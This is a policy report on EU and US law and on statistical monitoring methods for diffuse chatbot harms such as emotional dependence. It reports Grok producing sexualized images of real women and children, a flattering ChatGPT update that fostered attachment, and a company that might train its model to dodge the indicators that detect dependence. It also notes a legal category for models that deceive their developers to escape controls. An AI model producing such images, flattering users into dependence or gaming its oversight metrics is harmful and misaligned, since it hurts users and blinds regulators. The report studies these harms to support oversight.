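X shows what can happen when a company decides which of its systems to assess. It built the chatbot Grok into its social network and let users ask it to alter photos of real people. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to undress women and children in photos. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites figures from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate showing that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women on X in nine days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, also cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

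X had produced three annual risk reports by then. Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. One discussed child sexual abuse material but classified its spread as a "low risk item." The reports' sections on protecting minors mostly covered checking users' ages and controlling minors' access to the platform.

Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok. Based on the legal and technical links between the two, Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that Article 34 applies in both cases. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* seems to see Grok as part of X, saying that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, "as Grok is."

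On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into X's use of Grok. It is mainly examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, and whether X sent the Commission a separate risk assessment before adding it, as the Act requires for features likely to have a critical impact, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also extended an older case to cover X's announced switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

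The investigation is still open. The Commission's list of cases showed no preliminary findings on Grok by November 6, more than nine months after the investigation began, and Vergnolle was still waiting for an outcome on December 3. In its first case against X, the Commission took about seven months to reach preliminary findings and almost two years to impose a €120 million fine, which was unrelated to Grok. Vergnolle, writing as the EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect, asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of the ones it has.

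Each of these images has an identifiable victim, so the harm is not diffuse. A test before release can also catch this kind of harm, since a tester only had to ask Grok to undress someone in a photo. The case matters for diffuse harms because it will help decide what belongs in an assessment. If X can leave out a chatbot that posted illegal images in public, another company can more easily leave out one whose effects do not show in any single reply. A finding that Grok is a related system of X would also support the argument that chat is a related system of ChatGPT search.

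### Generative AI in the 2026 reports

According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), most companies treated AI as an emerging threat in their 2025 reports but discussed it in connection with many kinds of harm a year later. AliExpress, for example, wrote that generative AI had made fake reviews harder to tell from real ones.

Google's additions are the most relevant to diffuse harm. They include the risks of people using AI to think about suicide and self-harm, and of people having unhealthy relationships with chatbots. This goes somewhat beyond what the law clearly demands, since the Commission has designated Google Search and four other Google services but not the Gemini app. To act on the risk of unhealthy relationships, however, a regulator needs to know how many users have one and whether the number is rising. An assessment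 could start from a rough figure, such as OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment among ChatGPT users.

X acknowledged in its report that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce. But Scott and Jahangir found that X mostly described these images as coming from elsewhere, even though the Commission was investigating images made with Grok on X itself. A company that sees the cause as outside its service will look for ways to detect uploads, and has less reason to count how many such images its own chatbot makes or how many requests for them it refuses.

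TikTok reported labeling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether this was all the AI-generated video on the platform. If TikTok catches nine out of ten such videos, the total is about 84 million; if it catches half, about 151 million. Without knowing the share it misses, readers of next year's report won't be able to tell whether a higher count reflects more AI video or better detection. The number of labels also doesn't show how often people watched the videos or whether the labels affected what they believed.

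Scott and Jahangir searched the reports with an AI research tool that can miss passages worded differently from the search, so their findings about what companies included are more reliable than any about what companies left out. They also caution that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

### Services outside the strictest duties

Under the Digital Services Act, a chatbot's legal position depends more on the kind of service people use it in than on how it affects them. The table gives the likely position of several kinds of service. Some entries are inferences from the Act's definitions, which no court has applied to these products.

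| Service | Do the strictest duties apply? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT when it searches the web | Yes, from January 2027 |
| ChatGPT when it does not search | Disputed |
| A chatbot inside a designated platform, such as Grok in X | Probably |
| A companion app with fewer than 45 million monthly EU users | No |
| An office assistant that searches only an employer's files | Probably not |
| Another company's app built on an OpenAI model | Only if that app qualifies by itself |

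The threshold of 45 million users works reasonably well for harms that grow with the size of an audience, such as false rumors before an election. It works badly for dependence, which also grows with the time each person spends. If 5 million people talk to a companion app for two hours a day, they spend 10 million hours on it daily. If 100 million people use a search engine for three minutes a day, they spend 5 million hours on it, yet only the search engine would have to assess its effects on well-being.

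Services can also lose their designation. The Commission ended Stripchat's in May 2025 after determining that the adult site had fewer than 45 million users, and the strictest duties stopped applying to it four months later. In November 2026, ChatGPT was the only standalone chatbot on the Commission's list.

Companion apps might not come under the Act even if they grow, because an app that never searches the web is hard to describe as a search engine. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025), in *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes*, placed standalone chatbots in "a regulatory grey zone." Lorente and Gardhouse would read the definition broadly, arguing that even a model without web access answers from what it learned from the web, and so meets the same need as a search engine. This is plausible for someone asking about the causes of the First World War,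 but much less so for someone role-playing with a fictional boyfriend. Companion apps that let users publish characters for others to talk to might qualify more easily as platforms, for the same reason as custom GPTs.

An office assistant that searches only company files isn't a search engine under the Act, because it doesn't search "in principle, all websites." It isn't a platform either, because it publishes nothing to the public. Much of any loss of professional skills would happen at work, so it would probably fall largely outside the Act's reach.

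OpenAI also sells other companies access to its models through a programming interface, so that they can build the models into their own products. Ten such apps with 10 million EU users each could reach up to 100 million people without any of them passing the threshold. If the model encouraged users to rely on it, all ten apps might do the same, and the Digital Services Act would not require any company to assess the combined effect.

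### Harms outside Article 34

Even a fully covered service has to assess only the kinds of risk listed in Article 34. A narrowing of the information people see fits that list about as well as emotional dependence does, because the article names media pluralism and civic discourse. Lorente and Gardhouse point out that a search engine encourages people to look at several sources, while ChatGPT gives one coherent answer, which may discourage comparison and, over time, weaken critical thinking. They cite research in which Google users who saw an AI summary were about half as likely to click on links to other websites as those who did not. This shows a change in how people search, but it does not yet show that they reason less well.

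A regulator could argue that weaker critical thinking damages civic discourse, but the loss of other skills, such as programmers' ability to find errors without an assistant, is harder to fit into the list. Job loss is not on the list, and bringing it under fundamental rights would stretch that category a long way.

Omitting job loss probably does little damage, because labor statistics and employment policy deal with it better than a developer's own assessment could. Omitting lost skills is more serious, because a developer could change the product to help, for instance by having it ask students to attempt a problem before showing them the solution.

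### Where the AI Act takes over

The Digital Services Act regulates services, whereas the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to the company that provides the model. The strictest duties apply to models that pose systemic risk as the AI Act defines it. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties still apply when people use the model through an office assistant or another company's app, because they are tied to the model.

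According to Recital 118 of the AI Act, the Digital Services Act's system of risk assessment applies when a company builds a model into a service designated under that Act. The company may then be presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover emerge in the model. Help with making a biological weapon would probably be such a risk. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves, so it is unclear how much a company could rely on this one.

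This division makes sense in principle. OpenAI would test its models for dangerous capabilities under the AI Act and study ChatGPT's effects on its users under the Digital Services Act. But a thin report on well-being might be accepted under both laws. And if ordinary chat is not part of the designated service, only the AI Act would be left to address users' dependence, which it has so far done little about. OpenAI's framework for complying with the AI Act focuses on large single incidents.

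The AI Act and the Digital Services Act cover diffuse harm least well when it comes from apps built on another company's model. The AI Act applies to the model, but companies look mainly for catastrophic risks when they assess it. The Digital Services Act covers this kind of harm but usually doesn't apply to the app. The Commission, which enforces both laws against companies like OpenAI, has some basis for asking for more, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on public health and on society as a whole. It could start by having OpenAI estimate how many people show signs of dependence, first in ChatGPT, with and without search, and then in the largest apps built on the same models.

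## Deciding how much evidence justifies tighter rules

Suppose that every week OpenAI measures the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of dependence, and the share starts to rise. This could be the start of a serious problem or just a few unusual weeks. A regulator that waits until it is certain lets any real harm continue, but one that tightens the rules after every rise will end up restricting harmless products.

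### The cost-loss rule

Let *C* be the cost of tightening a rule, and *L* the loss that tightening would prevent if the product is harmful. If the probability of harm is *p*, the expected loss from doing nothing is *pL*. Tightening is better when *pL* exceeds *C*, which means when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*. If a measure costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20, the regulator should act when it thinks harm is more than 5% likely.

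*C* has to include what users would lose, such as comfort from a chatbot that most of them use without trouble. *Wait and see* (2026) analyzes a case in which waiting brings a benefit at every stage until a failure or a preventive action ends the process. Even in that case, the best policy is to act once the probability of failure passes a threshold.

The cost-loss rule depends on how likely the product is to be harmful, given the result and everything else the regulator knows. The 5% in this example is therefore unrelated to the 5% significance level that researchers use, which concerns how often a harmless product would produce a result at least as striking as the one observed.

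Suppose 100 of 1,000 chatbot features are harmful, and a study has a 50% chance of detecting the harm and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Studying all 1,000 would flag 50 harmful features and 45 harmless ones, so a flagged feature has a 53% chance of being harmful. Among the 905 that pass, 50 are harmful, or 5.5%. If a measure costs 1 and the harm would cause a loss of 20, the regulator should act when the probability of harm is above 5%, which includes the features that passed. If the only available measure cost 12, the threshold would be 60%, and a statistically significant result would not be enough.

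A regulator also needs less evidence to justify a measure it can lift than a permanent one. Suppose a restriction costs 1 a year for ten years and would prevent a loss of 20 a year if the product is harmful, and a one-year study will show whether it is. If the regulator can lift the restriction when the study clears the product, acting now risks only the first year's cost, and the threshold is 5%. If it can't, acting now costs 10 whatever the study finds. Waiting for the study costs nothing if the product is harmless and 29 if it is harmful (20 in the first year, then 9 for the remaining years of restriction), so the threshold for *p* rises to 10/29, or about 34%. A ban usually costs more per year, which raises the threshold further.

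The weak point of this method is *p*, since nobody knows how many chatbot features are harmful. A regulator can partly avoid the problem by calculating *C*/*L* first. If *C*/*L* is 2%, critics of tighter rules would have to argue that harm is less than 2% likely, which is hard to defend for a product nobody has studied. If it is 50%, the regulator needs much better evidence to justify tighter rules.

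### How a continuous alarm works

A regulator also needs a way to notice a gradual rise in the first place. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from factory quality control, adds up small deviations from normal until the total is too large to put down to chance:

*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *x*<sub>*t*</sub> − *k*)

Here *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is how far this week's figure lies above normal, in standard deviations. The formula subtracts a small allowance, *k*, every week so that ordinary variation does not build up. Analysts usually set *k* at half the rise they want to detect. *S*<sub>*t*</sub> is the running total, and the alarm goes off when it passes a chosen level, *h*.

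OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment can serve as the normal level. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* puts this at about 1.2 million people. Suppose the figure normally has a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points, and the regulator sets *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 4. The weekly figures below are invented.

| Week | Share of users | *x* | Running total *S* |
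|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.153% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.162% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.146% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.161% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.164% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.158% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 0.167% | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 0.159% | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 0.165% | 1.5 | 4.4 |

The alarm goes off in week 9, although no single week was even two standard deviations above normal. In week 3 the total would have been slightly negative, so the formula reset it to zero. *Debate*, an article about monitoring surgeons, explains that resetting the total prevents a run of good results from hiding a later deterioration.

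Prathapan, Samala and colleagues point out in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* that the method needs an initial period of normal readings. This is a serious limitation for chatbots. If many users were already dependent when OpenAI began counting, the alarm would treat that level as normal. Recalculating the baseline every year would have a similar effect, because each new baseline would include any slow rise so far.

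### False alarms, delay and multiple indicators

A higher alarm level produces fewer false alarms but delays detection of a real rise. The table uses run lengths that the software company SAS publishes for *k* = 0.5 and treats each reading as one week.

| Alarm level *h* | Average weeks until a false alarm | Average weeks to detect a rise of 1 standard deviation | Average weeks to detect a rise of 0.5 |
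|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | 17 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 27 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 38 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 51 |

Raising *h* from 4 to 5 lengthens the average wait for a false alarm from about six years to 18. It delays the detection of a large rise by two weeks, and the detection of a rise half as large by 11 weeks. These figures assume that each week's reading is independent of the last. False alarms would be more frequent than the table implies if, for example, a holiday made people lonely for three weeks in a row.

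The method works well when a system changes abruptly. Prathapan and colleagues simulated a hospital that suddenly began filtering its mammograms, which changed how often an AI model correctly cleared healthy patients. With *h* at 5, the alarm detected the change in about four days on average, and false alarms were roughly 990 days apart. Dependence would probably rise more gradually than this.

No formula can determine the alarm level. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of models that predict patients' risks, tested three levels on three sets of 16 runs each. At the middle level, all 27 false alarms came from one set, while in another the alarm missed seven of the 16 real changes. The study therefore recommends no default level. It advises setting an acceptable rate of false alarms in advance, using data from the population where the system is used, and weighing the consequences of delay against the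 work of reviewing false alarms.

Testing more indicators also produces more false alarms. A regulator that tests 100 indicators every quarter at the 5% level runs 400 tests a year and should expect 20 false alarms even if nothing is wrong. To reduce this to one a year, it would have to test at the 0.25% level, and would then need data on nearly twice as many people to detect the same effect.

Since 2007, Imperial College London has used CUSUM alarms to look for unusually high death rates in English hospitals after 122 kinds of diagnosis and procedure. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, explain that the designers kept false alarms rare because too many would erode confidence in the system. Each alarm has only a 0.1% chance of going off by accident in a year. But with about 135 hospital trusts, there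 are more than 16,000 alarms, so chance alone could produce up to 17 alerts a year. Over the three years studied, that would be 49 of the 255 alerts, or 19%.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied continuous alarms to something close to emotional dependence. The study analyzed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, or feeling attached to it, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The study's method allows for repeated looks at the data and divides a fixed chance of error among all the topics it tracks. It would have detected the rise by October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew the flattering update.

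That is an impressive result for public data, but the alarm would have detected a change in what people posted about, not harm itself. About a fifth of the posts that concerned therapy but not companionship were also personal stories about ChatGPT's positive impact. Reddit's users are younger, better educated and more often male than the general population. In October 2024, the alarm would have justified asking OpenAI for data but not restricting GPT-4o.

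### A ladder of responses

When an alarm goes off, the first step is to check the data. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of newborns' health, stresses that a signal shows only that the rate has changed, and that investigators have to find the cause. For chatbots, a new version of the software that detects attachment could set off the alarm without any change among users. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures rare conversations can greatly affect its figures, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

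If the rise remains after this check, the regulator can match its response to the strength of the evidence. The costs and losses below are invented and are in the same units.

| Response | Cost | Loss prevented if the harm is real | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request data | Very low | None directly | After any alarm that survives the data check |
| Require a study | Low | None directly | When the data cannot explain the rise |
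| Warn users | 1 | 10 | Harm is more than 10% likely |
| Restrict a feature | 11 | 50 | Harm is more than 25% likely |
| Withdraw the product | 41 | 90 | Harm is more than 75% likely |

The regulator should compare each response with the one before it. Withdrawal is worthwhile only when the probability is above 75%, because restricting a feature already prevents a loss of 50, and withdrawal adds a cost of 30 to prevent a further 40. The threshold would be 46% (41/90) if the only alternative were to do nothing. The first two responses prevent no harm themselves, but they are useful because they may move the probability past one of the later thresholds. A study that could not change the decision therefore isn't worth requiring.

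Warnings are easy to issue, but people can ignore them. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate, *q*, to the cost-loss rule, where *q* is the probability that someone acts on a warning. The expected cost after a warning is then *qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*. With a cost *C* of 1, a loss *L* of 20 and a probability of harm *p* of 10%, the expected cost without a warning is 2. A warning reduces this to 1 if everyone heeds it, but only to 1.8 if a fifth of people do. If false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, *q* falls further. Compliance may be especially low for warnings about dependence on chatbots, because the people most attached to a chatbot have the most to give up.

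The alerts about English hospitals start a similar sequence. Imperial College writes to the hospital and informs the national regulator, the Care Quality Commission, which may ask for a review of patients' notes and a plan for improvement. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) followed up 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013, of which the regulator pursued 154. Hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of the pursued alerts, but thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes in only 25%. Half of the pursued alerts involved errors in how hospitals had recorded diagnoses or procedures. The researchers had no comparable reviews from hospitals without an alert, where staff would probably also have found some care to improve.

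Deaths fell sharply after the alerts, but this doesn't show that the system worked. In figures from Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, the average hospital group with an alert had 3.77 deaths a month in the quarter before it and 2.49 in the quarter after, when most hospitals had not yet received a letter. Alerts tend to come at the end of an unusually bad period, and the next period is usually better whatever anyone does. A regulator that restricted a chatbot after an alert would probably see its indicator fall for the same reason, and could wrongly credit the new rule. Imposing the restriction on a random half of users first would help to show whether it worked.

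A company and a regulator can agree on some of these responses before an alarm goes off. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes preset error limits for medical AI. If a system exceeded them, its advice would get more human review or be suspended. In a hypothetical example, a model ranks patients by risk equally well for a year, while the probabilities it gives become increasingly inaccurate. The model would pass a single test at release, but the limits would flag it by month six. With similar limits, a chatbot company would know in advance which response a rise in user dependence would trigger.

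### Who has to prove what after an alarm

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calling for "evidence-based policy" was an established strategy for playing down risks. Advocates of precaution would therefore require a company to prove its product is safe once there are signs of harm. The company holds most of the data, and it benefits from withholding them if the regulator has to prove harm.

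AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* responds to the argument that precautionary measures are often premature, too restrictive and even unscientific, and may deprive people of AI's benefits. For instance, if a company had to prove its product safe after each of the 20 false alarms a year in the earlier example, it would spend the year trying to disprove chance findings. It might never succeed, because no study can rule out a very small effect.

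The dispute over social media and teenagers' mental health shows that more data may not settle whether tighter rules are justified. In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. They considered this too small to justify a change in policy. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues later reanalyzed the same surveys, separating social media from other screen use and girls from boys. They found considerably stronger links between social media use and poor mental health among girls.

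Part of the disagreement was about what counts as small. Suppose half of teenagers are heavy users and 10% of all teenagers are depressed. If heavy use explained 0.4% of the variation in depression, about 12% of heavy users would be depressed, compared with 8% of the others. Few parents would call that gap negligible if heavy use caused it. But the surveys could not establish the cause, because depression may lead teenagers to spend more time online.

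Two official reviews in 2023 reached compatible conclusions but differed over the burden of proof. The US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, said there was not enough evidence to conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. A committee of the US National Academies found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media causes changes in adolescent health at the population level. Murthy later called for warning labels, and Australia has since barred under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms. Someone who thinks serious harm is 40% likely could reasonably support the labels and oppose the ban.

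For AI, a sensible compromise is to shift more of the burden of proof to the company as evidence of harm grows. After a first alarm, the company would only have to supply data. If the rise survived the check and appeared in a second, independent source, the company would have, say, six months to complete a study approved by an outside body. If it missed the deadline, a restriction would take effect until the regulator lifted it. The company would not have to prove that its product was safe, and the regulator would still need strong evidence of harm to withdraw it.

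### How indicators lose their value

An indicator may stop working once a bad result would hurt the company being measured. Gasser and colleagues trace this idea to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that people who know how others assess them start to pursue the measure instead of its purpose. If a regulator could restrict ChatGPT when the share of attached users passed 0.2%, OpenAI would have a reason to define attachment more narrowly. It could also train the model to steer people away from the phrases that the detection software looks for, such as declarations of love for ChatGPT. The measured share could then fall even if those users still talked to ChatGPT for four hours a night.

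Measured behavior can change quickly without cheating, as it did when OpenAI's October 2025 update brought ChatGPT close to a perfect score on the test for emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found only 42% fewer undesired replies in conversations about reliance. The two comparisons used different older models, so the gap between their results is not evidence of gaming. But a test that a model almost always passes can show little further improvement, and a company could keep its score near 100% while users became more dependent.

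Gasser and colleagues recommend watching for signs that a measure is becoming unreliable, such as a sudden near-perfect score, very similar scores across the leading systems, or scores that improve while real-world outcomes do not. They also suggest using several measures that constrain one another, and evaluators with different incentives. To measure dependence, a regulator could combine the company's logs with a survey of users and an outside team's ratings of a random sample of conversations. A change to the company's detection software would then affect only the logs.

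More indicators would normally mean more false alarms, but the regulator can avoid this by responding only when several indicators agree. Suppose three independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. If the regulator responds only when at least two go off, its chance of a false alarm falls to 0.7% and its chance of detecting a real rise increases to 90%. Even if the company stopped one indicator from working, the other two would still both detect a real rise 64% of the time. In practice the three would not be fully independent, since one news story about chatbot romances could affect them all, so the real improvement would be smaller.

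Gasser and colleagues would also have every major evaluation framework expire on a set date unless reviewers confirm that it still tracks what it should. But if an indicator expired without a replacement, the regulator would have no alarm, and establishing a baseline for a new one takes time. The regulator should therefore run the old and new indicators side by side for about a year before retiring the old one.

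## Legal powers to change the rules for AI already in use

Even when checks support an alarm about a diffuse harm, a regulator needs a legal power to act on it. Each power has a trigger, which is a finding that permits or requires someone to act. Lawmakers wrote most of the triggers in AI law with accidents in mind.

To compare the laws, suppose a careful three-year study finds that a popular chatbot has left 2 million adults somewhat lonelier than they would otherwise be. Nobody became seriously ill, and no conversation broke the company's rules. Would the company have to report this, and could a regulator do anything about it?

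### Monitoring and incident reports in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its main duties after release on providers of high-risk systems, mostly systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, or safety components of regulated products. Article 72 requires providers to collect data on how a system performs for as long as it is in use. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the data must let the provider check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Software that grades pupils and steers their learning could pass that check every year while the pupils gradually lost the ability to work without it.

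Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, these are incidents or malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

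According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider has at most 15 days to report a serious incident after it or the business using the system learns of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement." The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

The increase in loneliness among the 2 million adults would not meet this definition, because mild loneliness is not serious harm to a person's health and the definition has no rule for adding up mild harms. The chatbot would probably not count as high-risk either, so neither article would apply to it.

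Some diffuse harms qualify as serious incidents under the clause on fundamental rights. If hiring software slightly marked down applications from women, the breach of EU equality law would be a serious incident, however little each applicant lost. The Act's definition of a widespread infringement refers to the "collective interests" of people in several member states, but it also requires a breach of EU law, so it does not cover a system that only makes people lonelier.

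The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 describes incident reports as an early warning of potentially harmful patterns. Reports can give early warning only if someone is looking for problems. Outsiders uncovered 95% of the incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues studied, and the reporting deadlines start only when the provider or the business using the system becomes aware of a problem.

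### What the Digital Omnibus did to Articles 72 and 73

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Union adopted on July 8, 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements for sensitive uses moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, and those for systems in regulated products moved to August 2, 2028. The Omnibus did not change the starting date of Articles 72 and 73, which are in Chapter IX and have applied since August 2, 2026. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the new dates apply only to three sections of Chapter III.

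That is less than it seems. The postponed sections contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, as well as the requirements that the monitoring is meant to check. Until those sections apply, Articles 72 and 73 are in force with almost nothing to apply to. (This is an inference from the dates, and a court could read them differently.)

The Omnibus also changed how the two duties will work:

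- The Commission was due to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. That gives providers flexibility, but it will make their results harder to compare.
- Some providers will report incidents to the Commission's AI Office instead of national authorities. They include companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, and those whose system is part of a very large platform or search engine. This should help with diffuse harm, since one office will see reports from the whole EU.
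- High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. By moving the starting date, the Omnibus enlarged this exempt group.

### Adding a use to the high-risk list

The Commission can bring more systems under these duties by changing the list of high-risk uses. It does this through a delegated act, a rule it makes under a power given to it by the EU's legislature. Parliament and the Council of member states then each have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.

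According to the European Commission's first yearly review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a new use can be added only if it falls within one of eight existing areas, such as education or employment. It must also pose a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed, so public concern alone is not enough.

For the review, the Commission consulted member states, received 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, and sorted 3,791 incidents from the OECD's database. Several respondents, including one member state, brought up AI companions or chatbots for mental support. The Commission replied that existing law might already cover the worst of them, and put the rest on a list for close monitoring. It treated addictive design the same way.

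This was a reasonable response to thin evidence, but the method favored harms that make the news. The Commission saw little reason to add software for independent learning, partly because it had found no incidents involving it, but a gradual loss of skills would not produce incidents. The incident data also ended in May 2025, a year before the report came out, so OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of emotional attachment came too late to be included.

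Better evidence might not have helped. The European Commission concluded that most self-help chatbots do not fit any use on the list, and companionship is hard to place in any of the eight areas. Adding an area requires new legislation, and according to the Commission's *Article 112* page, it does not have to consider new areas until August 2, 2028.

The list also classifies a system by its intended purpose, which suits a product that does one thing. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. It describes an AI agent that ran a vending machine, whose second version did much better in Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at The Wall Street Journal's headquarters. Similarly, a chatbot sold as an office assistant can become someone's closest confidant without any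 change to its intended purpose.

### Measures against general-purpose models

The AI Act's most promising trigger for acting on diffuse harm is the "qualified alert" in its rules for general-purpose models. A scientific panel of independent experts can send this alert to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level," according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. The panel can do so without an incident or a victim, but it must give written reasons and, as SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) shows, have the support of a simple majority of its members.

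After an alert, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to reduce the risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's enforcement powers began to apply on August 2, 2026.

The study of 2 million adults could support an alert. The company's best reply would be that the Act ties systemic risk to the advanced capabilities of the most powerful models, whereas loneliness comes from how a product interacts with its users. A small model that writes in a warm tone might cause the same harm. The Commission could rely on the definition's reference to public health, but nobody has tested either argument.

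The EU AI Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). If the AI Office applies the same four-part definition, this duty won't cover diffuse harm, for the same reasons that Article 73 doesn't.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over the systems it supervises. The AI Office can inspect offices, demand access to a system and order a company to keep data that it would otherwise delete. Such an order could preserve conversations long enough to follow users over time, although the AI Office may seek them only to check compliance with the AI Act. A recital in the Omnibus also limits the use of evidence gathered under the Digital Services Act. If officials learned from ChatGPT's yearly risk assessment that dependence was rising, they could use that information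 in an AI Act case only with OpenAI's consent.

### Reportable incidents in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

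- someone gains access to a model's weights or tampers with them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that raises catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The single-incident requirement excludes the harm to the 2 million lonelier adults, and would exclude it even if 200 million were affected. Even a suicide after months of reliance on a chatbot would not normally count, because the developer had not lost control of the model.

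California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, but the law gives no official the power to restrict a model. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review each year which models and developers the law should cover, and recommend changes to the legislature.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Act's final version closely follows California's law, so it probably excludes slow harms too.

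Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Audits suit slow harms better than incident reports because audits take place whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. But they would help with such harms only if auditors had to look beyond catastrophic risks.

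Another California law, SB 243, is better suited to diffuse harms. Starting in July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This report doesn't depend on a particular incident, and officials can compare each year's count with the previous one. However, the law covers suicide and self-harm but not dependence.

### The Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices

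The broadest American power, which long predates chatbots, is the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) authority to act against unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Unfairness* (1980), an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people," which is almost a definition of diffuse harm. But the statement also says that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, which is a serious problem for a case about loneliness. A case about financial harm would be easier to make. If a companion app led 2 million people to spend $5 a month more than they meant to, they would lose a total of $120 million a year.

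The FTC would also have to show that users could not simply have stopped using the chatbot. That is easier to argue for children, or for a design that weakens people's ability to stop, than for adults who enjoy the product. The comfort most users get from the chatbot would count in the company's favor.

If the FTC wins, it can order the company to stop the practice, and it can seek penalties if the company disobeys. It can also demand information before it suspects anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers.

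### Whether regulators have a trigger for slow harm

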